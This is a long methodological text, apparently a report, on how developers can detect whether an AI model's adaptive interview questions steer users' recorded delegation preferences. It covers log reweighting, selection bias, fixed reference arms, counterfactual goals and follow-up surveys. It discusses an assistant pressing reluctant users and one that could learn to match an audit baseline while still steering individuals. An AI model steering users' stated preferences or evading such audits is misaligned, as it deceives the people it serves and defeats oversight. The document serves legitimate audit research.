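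Suppose the log contains 3,200 interviews of five questions, and at each step the assistant chose between two wordings with probability one half. The developers want to evaluate a policy that always picks one definite wording at each step. An interview counts only if all five of its wordings match the policy's, which has a chance of $1/2^5$, or 1 in 32. Each matching interview gets a weight of $2^5 = 32$ and the others get zero, so about 100 of the 3,200 count. If half of these people said "act on its own", the formula's estimate has a standard error of about 7 points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which here means averaging the 100 matching interviews, reduces it to 5. The 95% interval still extends 10 points either way, too wide to detect the difference between forms A and B.

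The number of logged interviews that match a policy falls quickly as interviews get longer. With ten questions, the weight is 1,024 and only about three interviews match. The method works much better for policies close to the one that produced the data. If the developers want to fix just one of the five choices and leave the others random, the weight is 2 and half the interviews count.

The same 3,200 interviews can be used to evaluate any of the two billion rules, because each rule would match about 100 of them. The developers can therefore search the log for policies that shift the recorded answers. But the highest of so many noisy estimates will be far too high, so they should test any suspicious policy on new users.

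All of this depends on the assistant having saved the probability of each question when it asked it. If it didn't, the developers can try to reconstruct the probabilities from what they know about the users, but the results will be wrong if the assistant relied on information they didn't keep, such as how full a calendar looked that morning. Reusing the logs is even harder when a language model composes its questions freely. Its developers can often compute the probability of a particular sentence, but that probability is tiny, and another policy would hardly ever produce the same words. It is more practical to have the model draw from a numbered list of approved questions and save each question's number and probability.

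The log must also have *overlap*, which means that $p$ had some chance of asking whatever $q$ would ask in the same situation. If the assistant never asked heavy delegators about payments, no weighting can reveal what they would have said. The formula still returns an estimate, but it leaves those people out, and a longer log doesn't correct the error. The average weight is a useful check. It should be about 1, as it is when 100 interviews out of 3,200 have a weight of 32. An average well below 1 suggests that $q$ leads to conversations the log doesn't contain.

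Ending the interview is also a choice, so its probability needs to be recorded. If an assistant always stops as soon as a user answers "act on its own", the logs can't show how many of those users would have reversed that answer at the next question.

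## Bias from adaptive question choice when no answer is influenced

An assistant that stops asking as soon as it hears "act on its own" can distort its records without influencing any answer. Suppose Ana would let it act alone on half of all tasks. Under one policy, the assistant asks her about four random tasks and records the share on which she says "act on its own", which averages 50%. Under another, it asks about random tasks one at a time, stops at the first "act on its own", and records the share up to that point. Half the time she says it on the first question, and the record is 100%. A quarter of the time she says it on the second, for a record of 50%, and an eighth of the time on the third, for 33%. The average record under this policy is 69%.

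Ana would give the same answer to each question under either policy, so the 19-point gap is entirely a selection effect. The stopping policy always ends on an answer that raises the share, which leaves out later questions that might have lowered it again.

The example is adapted from Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* They give a formula for the bias of an average when earlier results decide how many observations go into it:

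$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,\, N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the recorded share and $N$ is the number of questions it is based on. The covariance is positive if longer interviews tend to give higher shares and negative if they tend to give lower ones. Under the stopping policy, longer interviews give lower shares, so the recorded share is too high.

Other policies push the record down. Suppose the assistant asks Ana about one payment, and asks about another only if she says "act on its own". If she would say that about half of all payments, the record is 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5% instead of 50%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that when the first result is high by chance, further observations pull the average back towards the truth, but when it is low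 by chance, the policy moves on and the low figure stays. *Bandit* algorithms, which choose repeatedly among options and favor those that have done well so far, behave like this, and *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) notes that their averages are systematically too low. The direction of a selection effect depends on the policy's rules, so an auditor can't assume that it will favor the assistant.

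### Asking about options that look equally good

Market researchers ran into a subtler version of this problem in *conjoint analysis*, which uses a person's comparisons of whole products to estimate how much each feature is worth to them. Each comparison takes time, so researchers try to choose informative ones. Toubia, Hauser and Simester explain in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that a choice between two products is most informative when, judging by earlier answers, the person is equally likely to pick either. Either choice then rules out about half of the remaining possibilities.

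A widely used Sawtooth Software program, which accounted for 37% of the company's sales in 2001, applies a related rule called *utility balance*. It shows people pairs of products whose values, as estimated so far, are as close as possible, and asks how much they prefer one to the other. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that this rule biases the estimates. A case with two features illustrates why.

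Suppose Ana values having the assistant move meetings without asking at 2 points, and having it pay bills without asking at 1 point. The assistant first asks how much more she values the help with meetings. The true answer is 1, but her answer has an error of +2 or −2 with equal probability, perhaps because she has just had an unusual week, so she says either 3 or −1. The assistant then asks for the value of whichever feature her first answer implies she values less, and she answers without error. It calculates the other value from her two answers.

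| Error in the first answer | First answer | Feature measured next | Estimate for meetings | Estimate for bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 3 | Bills | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | Meetings | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Average | 1 | – | 3 | 2 |

The errors average zero, but both estimates are on average 1 point too high, which is 50% too high for meetings and 100% too high for bills.

A fixed policy that always measured bills second would not have this problem. Its estimate for bills would always be 1, and its estimate for meetings would be 4 or 0, which averages to the true value of 2. A negative error would lower the estimate for meetings as often as a positive error raised it. The adaptive policy measures meetings directly after a negative error, so the error raises the estimate for bills instead.

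This could change what the assistant does. Help with bills is worth only 1 point to Ana, so if the risk of a wrong payment takes away 1.5 points, she is better off being consulted. But in half of its interviews, the adaptive policy estimates the value of the help at 3 points, which would lead the assistant to pay the bills without asking.

Hauser and Toubia trace the bias to the *winner's curse*, a result from auction theory. When several companies bid for an oil field of uncertain value, the highest bidder is likely to be the one that overestimated it most, and so pays too much. Similarly, a policy of choosing the most evenly matched pair is especially likely to select pairs that look evenly matched only because of errors in earlier answers. The next answer then tends to show a bigger difference than predicted, and the estimates usually rise to fit it.

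When a product has two features and the errors average zero, both values are biased upward by the same amount, so the smaller value is overstated by a larger proportion. Hauser and Toubia prove this only for two features and rely on simulations for more realistic products.

### Simulated and real buyers of laptop bags

Their main simulation concerned a laptop bag with nine optional features, such as a handle and a logo, and two possible prices, $100 and $70. The 1,000 simulated respondents all had the same values, with the handle worth 10 points, the other features 30 to 100 points each, and the $30 saving 20 points. Each respondent answered 20 adaptive comparisons with random errors that averaged zero. The researchers estimated the values by *least squares*, which finds the values that come closest to reproducing the answers. The estimates were 10.6% to 18.1% too high, with errors of about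 18% for the two smallest values, the handle and the saving.

The same bias towards high values made most features look less valuable in dollars, because the researchers priced each feature by dividing its estimated value by that of the $30 saving. They had overestimated the saving by a larger proportion than the expensive features. The most valuable feature, the boot, was worth $150 to these buyers but was estimated at $142. A manufacturer relying on that estimate would wrongly leave it out if it cost $145 to add.

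In further simulations to test the explanation, the average bias fell from 4.21 points to 0.11 when the policy chose randomly among suitable comparisons instead of selecting balanced ones. The bias disappeared when the researchers kept the questions that the adaptive policy had chosen but gave the respondents new random errors. It also disappears in Ana's case if her first answer gets a new random error after the second question is chosen. If the assistant measures bills second, the estimate for meetings is then 4 or 0, which averages to the true value of 2. If it measures meetings second, the estimate for bills is 3 or −1, which averages to the true value of 1. The bias therefore came from the link between each question and the errors that led to it, not from the questions themselves.

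Hauser and Toubia also reanalysed an experiment with real people, in which 88 randomly assigned respondents answered fixed questions about the bag and 80 answered adaptive ones. They report that the adaptive questions produced values 42% larger on average. The estimated value of a handle was $27.91 with the adaptive questions and $15.54 with the fixed ones, so a manufacturer that could add a handle for $20 would do so based on the first estimate but not the second.

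Selection is unlikely to explain all of this gap, which is far larger than in the simulation and varies much more from feature to feature. The value of a change in the bag's size rose from 7.3 to 38.2 points, while the value of the logo fell from 24.3 to 18.4. The two groups were small and may have differed by chance, and respondents vary in their tastes and make errors. People may also have changed how they answered, which would be a reporting effect. Earlier researchers had suggested that respondents try to use the whole answer scale, so someone who sees only evenly matched products may exaggerate small differences.

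The researchers call the effects modest. They put the simulated bias at about 12% to 18%, compared with typical errors in real answers of about 21% of a product's total value. They expect the bias to matter only for decisions that depend closely on the estimates. This seems fair for laptop bags, but an assistant that stores an estimate and acts on it every day has more chances to repeat the mistake.

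### When people differ from one another

Adaptive questions can make estimates too low if a company pools everyone's answers instead of estimating each person's values separately. Suppose Ana values help with meetings at 3 and help with bills at 1, Ben values them at 1 and 3, and both answer without error. Each feature is worth 2 on average. After a first comparison, the assistant asks each user about the feature that looks less valuable to them, which is bills for Ana and meetings for Ben. Both answer 1. An analyst who treated these second answers as typical would value each feature at half its true average.

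When Hauser and Toubia gave their simulated respondents different tastes and pooled the answers, the estimates averaged 32.2 points, 41% below the true average of 54.6. The technical appendix to *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* reports two tests of the cause. With the same questions and people but new errors, the estimate stayed low, at 31.8. With the same questions but new people with new tastes, it rose to 55.6, close to the truth. This time the bias came from matching questions to people's real tastes, so it would remain even if nobody made errors.

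Among the real respondents, pooling the answers gave values 53% lower for the adaptive questions than for the fixed questions, whereas estimating each person separately gave values 42% higher. Both calculations used the same answers from the adaptive group, so an auditor has to test the calculation the assistant actually uses to produce its records, as well as the questions.

### Can the analyst ignore how the questions were chosen?

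Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that once the data are in, the analyst can ignore the way the policy chose its questions. Their argument uses the *likelihood*, which is the probability that a candidate set of values gives to the data actually collected. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, explain the reasoning and extend it to choices between products. Let $\theta$ stand for Ana's values, $x_t$ for the question at step $t$, $y_t$ for her answer and $h_t$ for all the earlier questions and answers. The likelihood of her whole interview is

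$$L(\theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(x_t \mid h_t)\; P(y_t \mid x_t, \theta).$$

$Q$ is the policy's chance of asking that question, and $P$ is Ana's chance of giving that answer. If the policy knows nothing about Ana except what is in $h_t$, then $Q$ doesn't contain $\theta$. It multiplies the likelihood of every candidate by the same number and can't affect which candidate fits best. (Inverse-probability weighting relies on a similar cancellation, except that there the chances of the answers drop out.)

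To avoid bias from adaptive question choice, the analyst has to keep every answer that helped to choose a later question. Danaf and colleagues simulated 10,000 people who chose among monthly travel plans in 16 rounds. The first two rounds offered random plans, then a recommender picked plans to suit each person's earlier choices. Access to public transport was worth $100 a month on average. The researchers estimated this value at $96 from the first three rounds together, but at $191 from the third round alone, because the recommender had already steered people who liked public transport towards plans that included it. Adding later rounds reduced the error.

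Danaf and colleagues point out that Hauser and Toubia broke this rule. Sawtooth's program first asks people how important each feature is and uses the replies to choose comparisons, but the simulation left those replies out of the estimates. This omission can't fully explain the bias, because the calculation for Ana uses both of her answers and its estimates are still too high on average.

The argument also assumes that the first question is independent of Ana's unrecorded preferences, that those preferences stay the same during the interview, and that the formula for $P$ correctly describes how people answer. An assistant could easily break these conditions. If it chooses its next question partly by how hesitant Ana sounds but stores only her words, $Q$ depends on something related to her preferences that the analyst can't see. If an earlier question changes her later answers, $P$ is wrong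 because it leaves out the influence the audit is meant to detect.

The policies' average records can differ even when all the conditions hold. Danaf and colleagues distinguish a *consistent* estimate, which approaches the truth as the data grow, from an *unbiased* one, which is right on average for a given amount of data. Likelihood-based estimates may be consistent but biased, and an assistant that asks each user only a few questions never collects enough data for the bias to fade.

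Suppose Ana says "check first" about one task and "act on its own" about the next. The share that best fits these answers is 50%, whether the assistant stopped because of her second answer or had always planned to ask two questions. But a two-question plan will also produce interviews that end with "check first", and the stopping policy never will. The average recorded share is therefore 50% under the two-question plan and 69% under the stopping policy, even though the same answers give the same estimate under both.

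If 1,000 users all shared Ana's preferences, an analyst could recover their true rate of saying "act on its own" by pooling their interviews. The stopping policy would collect 1,000 such replies among about 2,000 answers, or 50%. But this works only if the users are alike. If half of them would say "act on its own" about 90% of tasks and the other half about 10%, the reluctant users would answer far more questions before the assistant stopped, and the pooled share would be only about 18%, although the true average is still 50%. A likelihood-based analysis can correct for this if it models the differences between users properly. That may give the developers a good estimate for the whole population, but it doesn't correct the individual records that the assistant acts on.

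### Respondents who cannot be influenced

The developers can estimate a selection effect by running both policies on simulated respondents who can't be influenced. Such a respondent has fixed preferences, and its answer depends only on those preferences, the content of the question and random error. The wording, the earlier questions and the assistant's replies make no difference to it. If the policies still produce different average records, the cause must be which questions they ask, when they stop or how they calculate the result. Subtracting this gap from the one found in a randomised experiment with real users gives

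$$\text{remainder} = \text{net effect among real users} - \text{net effect among simulated respondents}.$$

Suppose 1,000 users go through the stopping policy and another 1,000 through the four-question policy, and the average records are 75% and 50%, a net effect of 25 points. The developers simulate both policies, assuming that every user would say "act on its own" for half of all tasks, and get 69% and 50%. They therefore attribute 19 points to selection. The remaining 6 points (95% interval about 3 to 8) suggest that the stopping policy also changed some answers.

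That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about users. If half of them would say "act on its own" for 90% of tasks and the other half for 10%, the four-question policy still records 50% on average, but the stopping policy records 60%. The selection effect is only 10 points, and the unexplained part grows from 6 points to 15. The same experimental results would lead the developers to a very different conclusion about how much the assistant had influenced people's answers.

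The four-question interviews can help the developers choose between these assumptions. If all users are like Ana, only 12.5% of them should give the same answer to all four questions. If they are divided into 90% and 10% groups, about 66% should. The developers should fit their response model to interviews like these, in which the questions don't depend on the answers, and check that it reproduces both the average and the pattern of answers. If several models fit about equally well, the developers should report the selection effect under each.

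The bias also depends on the size of the random errors. With errors of ±2, Ana's two values came out 1 point too high. If the errors were ±0.5, her first answer would be 1.5 or 0.5, so meetings would always look more valuable, the assistant would always measure bills next, and the bias would be zero. With errors of ±3, the bias would be 1.5 points. Real people may make larger errors on some questions than on others. Hauser and Toubia estimated that errors in the laptop bag experiment were 16% larger for adaptive questions than for fixed ones, so a simulation that applied the fixed-question error to both would probably understate the selection effect.

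The simulated respondents' answers should come from an explicit formula or a table of probabilities. A language model told to play a user is a poor substitute, because the wording and the earlier conversation may sway it as they sway a person. A formula or table is straightforward to use if the assistant draws its questions from a numbered list. If the assistant writes its questions freely, the developers must first decide which differently worded questions have the same content, and a mistake there could make a wording effect look like an effect of question selection.

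The remainder includes any error in the response model as well as sampling error, so the developers also shouldn't read it as a pure measure of influence on answers. It could be near zero because changes in opposite directions cancel out. It is the strongest evidence of influence when it stays well away from zero under every response model that fits the fixed interviews.

If most of the gap comes from selection, rewording the questions won't close it. The developers could instead change the stopping rule, the choice of questions or the calculation that turns answers into a record. For conjoint analysis, Hauser and Toubia recommend an adaptive method that asks about whatever the earlier answers leave most uncertain, instead of looking for evenly matched products. In earlier simulations its bias was at most 1%, so questions can be adapted to each person without much distortion. The developers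 would still need to rerun their own simulation after any change, since a rule that works for laptop bags may behave differently with an assistant's questions.

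## A fixed questionnaire as the reference

The assistant may keep changing its questions after release, and its developers can't repeat every experiment and simulation each time. They can instead set aside a small random group of users, the *reference arm*, whom the assistant never questions. These users answer a *fixed protocol*, a questionnaire whose content does not depend on the respondent's answers or on any learner. Every month, the developers compare the preferences recorded for this group with everyone else's. Because the questionnaire stays the same while the assistant's questions change, the developers can track how the effect of those questions changes over time.

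### Setting up the reference arm

The developers should choose users for the reference arm at random from all new users, before any of them answers a question. For example, if 10,000 people sign up in a month, the developers might assign 500 of them to the reference arm.

The protocol fixes the questions, their order, the answer options, any remarks between questions and the calculation that turns answers into a record. It has no follow-ups for people who say "check first". It must produce the same kind of record as the assistant does.

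An ordinary web form can administer the protocol, but then a gap might come from the difference between a form and a conversation. To avoid this, the developers could show the fixed questions in the assistant's usual chat window without using a language model. Keeping the questioning fixed is harder with voice. Tirumala and colleagues note that none of the three studies of AI voice interviewers they reviewed reported invented questions or questions asked out of order. But they also see an advantage in these systems explaining questions on request and asking again when an answer is ambiguous. Either behavior would make the questioning depend on the respondent, so recorded speech would be safer.

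The assistant must not see the reference answers or be trained on them. If the developers trained it to match the reference arm's 54% for "act on its own", it could reach 54% while still steering some users toward that option and others away from it. The gap between the arms would then be zero, and the audit would no longer have an independent standard. The assistant does need to know a reference user's setting to work for that person, so the developers should also keep these users' later sessions out of the training data.

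### How small a gap the arm can reveal

With 500 people in the reference arm, 9,500 outside it and answers that divide about evenly, the standard error of the gap is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500} + \frac{0.25}{9500}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be about 2.8 times as large, or 6.4 points. The arm would probably catch the 8-point difference between forms A and B but would often miss one of 4 points.

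Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with a million users outside the reference arm, the standard error would be 2.2 points. To halve the detectable gap without more sign-ups, the developers would have to put about 2,550 of the 10,000 users in the reference arm, so a quarter of their customers would never get the adaptive interview.

They could also pool the months. A year's data would contain 6,000 reference users and 114,000 others, enough to detect a gap of 1.9 points if the gap stayed much the same all year. If the assistant changed in December in a way that moved its records by 12 points, the effect would average 1 point over the year. They would probably miss it in the pooled figures but find it in December's alone. A change in the gap from one month to the next is harder to detect than the gap itself, because both months contribute error, and the change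 would have to be about 9 points to be detected.

### The rise in unemployment that never came

Statistical offices make a similar comparison when they replace an old questionnaire. The Current Population Survey, which interviews about 60,000 American households a month, is the source of the official US unemployment rate. In the early 1990s, the government prepared a new questionnaire for interviewers with laptops, to replace one that had hardly changed since 1967. From July 1992 to December 1993, interviewers tried the new questionnaire on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month, while the official survey kept using the old one. Both versions skipped some questions depending on earlier answers, so neither was strictly a fixed protocol, but no learner chose the questions.

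*Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*, by Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb, reports that unemployment in 1993 averaged 7.3% in the parallel survey and 6.8% in the official one. The margin of error at 90% confidence was 0.2 points, so chance was unlikely to explain the difference. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the new questionnaire to raise the official rate by 0.45 points. It could not separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of using laptops, because it lacked the money to put the old questionnaire on computers and the new one was too complicated for paper.

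In January 1994 the two surveys swapped questionnaires. The official survey adopted the new one, and the parallel survey used the old one until May. If the new questionnaire raised measured unemployment, the parallel survey should then have shown a lower rate than the official survey, but its rate stayed higher.

Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, explained this by adding a second effect to the calculation. Let $m$ be the effect of the new questionnaire and $c$ the effect of belonging to the parallel survey, whatever its questions. The gap between the parallel and official rates is then

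$$\text{before the swap: } c + m, \qquad \text{after the swap: } c - m.$$

Half the difference between the two gaps gives $m$, and half their sum gives $c$. Polivka and Miller's full model, which also allowed for the overlap between one month's households and the next, estimated $m$ at 0.079 points (standard error 0.076) and $c$ at 0.41. The 95% interval for the questionnaire's effect runs from about −0.07 to 0.23 points, well short of the predicted half point. Nearly all of the original gap came from the parallel survey itself.

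Their calculation assumes that each questionnaire had the same effect before and after the swap. This assumption might fail, since 88% of the households in each sample had already answered the other version at the time of the swap. But Polivka and Miller argue that such carryover should have shrunk or reversed the gap, and the gap did neither. A separate estimate of the change, based on employers' records and unemployment insurance claims, was also about 0.08 points.

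They could not establish what had raised the rate in the parallel survey, but they suspected several causes. The parallel sample followed the design of a national crime survey, whereas the official sample represented each state. The parallel survey also had its own supervisors and, before the swap, its own interviewers. In focus groups, some supervisors said that the official survey's interviewers had larger caseloads and so less time to pursue households that didn't respond at first. If unemployed people are overrepresented in such households, reaching more of them would by itself raise the rate. Respondents and interviewers may also have behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment, which researchers call a Hawthorne effect.

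The assistant's developers could easily repeat this mistake. Drawing the reference arm at random from the same users removes differences between the samples, but the reference arm may still get more reminders, a different consent notice or a more attentive support team. To test for this with a version of the swap, the developers can freeze a copy of the assistant's current policy and run it for another 500 random users with the reference arm's notices, reminders and other procedures. If these users' records differ from those of ordinary users during the same period, the procedures are affecting the results.

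The swap did confirm some of the early predictions, particularly for women's employment.

| Measure | Change predicted from the parallel survey | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | +0.5 points | +0.08 points (not significant) |
| Share of women in work | +0.7 points | +0.84 points |
| Share of men in work | −0.6 points | −0.25 points |

The new questionnaire also changed the recorded make-up of the unemployed but barely changed their number. The share out of work for 15 weeks or more rose by 5.6 points, from 34.9%, and the share returning to the job market rose by 7.8 points, from 24.6%. The assistant's developers should likewise compare answers about particular tasks, such as payments and meetings, as well as the overall percentage for "act on its own".

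Running two surveys in parallel is expensive. The UK's Office for National Statistics is running its old Labour Force Survey beside an online-first replacement and hopes to switch in November 2027. The overlap is meant to allow detailed comparisons of quality, according to *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) from OSR, the country's statistics regulator. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) acknowledges that running the two side by side affects the quality of both. Earlier in 2026, the old survey lost some interviews because of a shortage of telephone interviewers. A questionnaire for 500 app users needs far fewer staff, but a neglected reference arm can still produce gaps of its own.

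### Building the default into the goal

A reference arm can reveal that the assistant is steering, but the assistant still benefits from doing so. Armstrong and colleagues would remove the benefit by changing the learner's goal. They illustrate this with a goal written on paper in an envelope. If the learner must pursue the goal that someone put there an hour ago, it can't change that goal. If it must pursue whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must pursue the goal that the envelope *would have contained* in an hour if nobody had switched the learner on, writing its own goal achieves nothing, because what it writes is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

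In the general version, the designers choose a default policy $\pi$ and define the goal as what the learner would have learned by following it:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

Here $\mu$ is one way the world might be, including what each person would answer, and $R$ is a possible goal. The original learning process $\rho$ assigns goals to complete histories $h_n$, and the new rule $\eta_\pi$ assigns them to worlds. The sum runs over every history that could have happened under the default policy, weighted by its probability. The learner's actual choices don't appear in the sum, so the new process is uninfluenceable.

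Armstrong and colleagues tested this in their grid with the money (worth 10 to a banker) and the stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), where every move carries a penalty of 0.1. The default policy is to go to the mother, so the correct career is whichever one she would name. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the career named by the first parent it asks, with a *counterfactual* agent, which adopts the career the mother would name, whether or not it asks her.

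| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |

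In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say. The standard agent still goes to ask her, because it becomes a banker only by hearing her answer, and the detour lowers its reward by 0.4. In the last case, neither agent knows the answers, and the standard agent saves two moves by asking the father. It averages 5.2 by its own measure. But the parents disagree half the time, and then it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3 by the mother's standard, which brings its average by that standard down to 2.45.

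The researchers stipulated that the mother was the correct parent to ask, and these results depend on that choice. If the default had been to ask the father, the agent that asked him would have earned the full 5.2, while one that asked the mother would have earned 2.25. The construction prevents the learner from choosing whom to treat as the authority, but the designers still have to choose someone.

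It also requires knowing what Ana would have said to the fixed protocol, which nobody can observe once the assistant has questioned her. The developers would have to predict her answer from those of similar users who did get the fixed protocol. The assistant would then be learning from those users, so they could no longer serve as the reference arm, and the developers would need a separate group for the audit.

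### Constant, but not neutral

The main objection to both the reference arm and the counterfactual goal is that keeping a wording fixed doesn't make it neutral. Interviewers for the old Current Population Survey, for example, had instructions to ask anyone who seemed to be a homemaker whether she had spent most of the previous week "keeping house or something else". They then asked about work, "not counting work around the house". Women with a few hours of paid work could easily conclude that the question didn't apply to them. In the new version, interviewers asked everyone about any work for pay, and Polivka and Miller estimate that the redesign added the equivalent of about 750,000 women to the employment count. An auditor who treated the old questionnaire as neutral would have concluded that the new one overstated women's employment.

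The assistant's developers could make the same mistake. Suppose their fixed protocol uses form A, "Shall I just take care of things for you?", and records 54% of users as preferring "act on its own". If the assistant asks form B once and accepts the answer, it records 46% for that option and appears to steer people towards "check first". If it starts with form B and presses reluctant users until the figure reaches 54%, it appears to have no influence.

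A fixed questionnaire may be biased, but it is still useful for detecting change because, unlike the assistant, it can't adapt to get easier answers. If the gap between the assistant's results and the reference arm's grows from zero to 12 points in six months while the reference arm stays at 54%, the assistant's questioning has probably changed, regardless of which wording is better.

The developers can also use several fixed protocols, written by people who disagree about what a fair question would be. Suppose three protocols record 46%, 50% and 54%. If the assistant records 71%, its figure is higher than all three, so the finding doesn't depend on which one is the reference. If it records 52%, its net effect is within the range that reasonable wordings produce, and the developers can't conclude that it is steering. Using more protocols makes each comparison less precise, since dividing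 500 people between two protocols raises the detectable gap for each from 6.4 to 9 points. The protocols may also share a bias if everyone who writes them works for the assistant's developer.

### Judging the record by later choices

Another reply is to judge every questioning policy by an outside measure, such as how well its records predict people's later choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared choices with written instructions this way in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. They asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between two lotteries, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The participants then made 13 new, similar choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agent. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, predict the new choices from either the earlier choices or the instructions.

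Claude's predictions were right 74% of the time when it saw 13 of a person's earlier choices and 71% when it saw the person's written instructions, compared with 65% when it knew nothing about the person. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they weren't ones on which almost everyone agrees. The instructions seem to have been less useful because of how people write them. When Claude wrote the instructions itself from the same 13 choices, its predictions were right 73% of the time.

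The advantage of choices is small, at about 0.4 of a question in 13. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to say which of the two the agent should use. Among those for whom one worked better, 56% picked that one, which is not significantly more than half. The developers therefore can't rely on Ana to say which of two records describes her better.

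The test also somewhat favours choices, because it used them to predict a second set of choices designed to resemble the first. Slovic's gamblers ranked the same bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. If Ellis and Huang had asked for prices in the second part, the earlier choices might have predicted the answers less well. A criterion outside the competing policies still involves a way of eliciting preferences, and someone has to argue that it is the relevant one. For the assistant, the actions that users reverse during a trial week are a reasonable candidate, because the purpose of asking is to avoid unwanted actions.

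An outside criterion is also useless if none of the records predicts it. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) used an outside criterion to compare adaptive and fixed questions. A language model interviewed 46 adults, who then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas. For 26 of the adults, the researchers could compare the model's adaptive follow-ups with four fixed ones. A second model correctly predicted 40.2% of these adults' dilemma answers from the interview with adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% from the interview with fixed ones. The 95% interval for the difference was −2.8 to +4.2 points.

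The test could hardly have shown which kind of question was better, because neither kind of interview gave the model useful information about these decisions. Across all 46 participants, guessing the most common answer to each dilemma was right 40.7% of the time, and the model scored 39.2% with no information about the person. This result is therefore little evidence that the two kinds of question are equally good. The developers should first check that at least one policy's records predict reversals better than a guess that ignores those records.

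### Drift, dropout and misunderstanding

The meaning of a question can change even if its wording stays fixed. The Current Population Survey used "layoff" to mean a temporary loss of work from which the person expected to be recalled, but by the late 1980s most Americans used the word to mean losing a job permanently. The new questionnaire therefore asked people who said they were on layoff whether they expected to go back. According to Cohany and colleagues, nearly 60% of them did not meet the survey's definition.

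The meaning of "act on its own" could drift in the same way, from sending routine replies to negotiating a lease. If the assistant uses the same words as the fixed protocol, the drift affects both groups and mostly cancels out of the gap between them, which is an advantage over comparing this year's records with last year's. But if the assistant's wording is updated and the protocol's isn't, a gap can appear without any steering. When the developers need to revise the protocol, they should give the old and new versions to random halves of the reference arm for a while to link the two series. Six months with 250 people a month on each version would let them detect a difference of about 5 points.

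People may also be more willing to finish one kind of questioning than the other. If 50 of the 500 reference users abandon the form and 54% of the rest say "act on its own", the figure for all 500 could be from 48.6% to 58.6%. It isn't obvious which group will lose more people. Participants in the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues gave the AI interview good ratings, but many said they would rather have the standard survey next time. Those who had chosen to speak to the AI strongly preferred it.

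Gaps are hardest to interpret when the assistant clarifies something that the fixed protocol leaves unclear. Barari and colleagues cite Schober and Conrad's finding that people misunderstand fewer survey questions when they and the interviewer can ask each other for clarification. A fixed questionnaire doesn't allow this, and nearly everyone may misread a question in the same way. The old Current Population Survey asked about "last week", meaning a particular Sunday to Saturday, but fewer than 20% of respondents understood it that way.

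Suppose Ana assumes that "act on my own" includes paying bills, so she answers "check first" under the fixed protocol. If the assistant explains that it always asks before spending money, she may choose "act on its own" instead. This counts as influence because her recorded answer depends on the questioning policy, but the second answer is probably the better record. The developers can test whether misunderstanding explains the gap by adding the same clarification to a second fixed protocol, much as the new Current Population Survey gave everyone the exact dates of the week. If 46% choose "act on its own" under the first protocol, 56% under the second and 58% with the assistant, misunderstanding probably accounts for most of the 12-point gap. Someone other than the assistant should write the clarification, because a sentence such as "I only handle the small things" can both inform and persuade.

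## Follow-up questions that test whether a change lasts

When a remark from the assistant leads a user to switch from "check first" to "act on its own", the stored record doesn't show whether the user's view has changed. The user may have agreed just to end the conversation. To distinguish a reporting effect from a lasting change, the developers need to have someone other than the assistant ask the user again later.

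### Asking both groups the same question

The developers randomly assign each user to one of two questioning policies. Four weeks later, a research company that doesn't know which policy each user had e-mails everyone the same question. Someone other than the assistant has to ask it because users may keep telling the assistant what they think it wants to hear.

During those four weeks, the assistant should treat both groups alike. Normally it would act on the answers it had recorded, so one group would contain more people with a month's experience of an assistant that acts without checking first. That experience could change what they want. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people were randomly assigned to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. When asked whom they would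 choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. To keep such effects out of the comparison, the assistant could check with everyone before acting until the follow-up is over.

Suppose policy $p$ opens with form A and presses reluctant users twice, while policy $q$ asks form B once. As before, $p$ records 71% for "act on its own" and $q$ records 46%. The first three rows of the table show possible follow-up results for this case, and the last two show a case where the records agree.

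| Recorded under $p$ and $q$ | Gap | Follow-up answers | Gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71% and 46% | 25 points | 50% and 50% | 0 | Reporting effect, or a change of view that faded within four weeks |
| 71% and 46% | 25 points | 56% and 46% | 10 points | Partly lasting change |
| 71% and 46% | 25 points | 72% and 48% | 24 points | Mostly lasting change |
| 55% and 55% | 0 | 58% and 48% | 10 points | One policy raised a matter that users went on thinking about |
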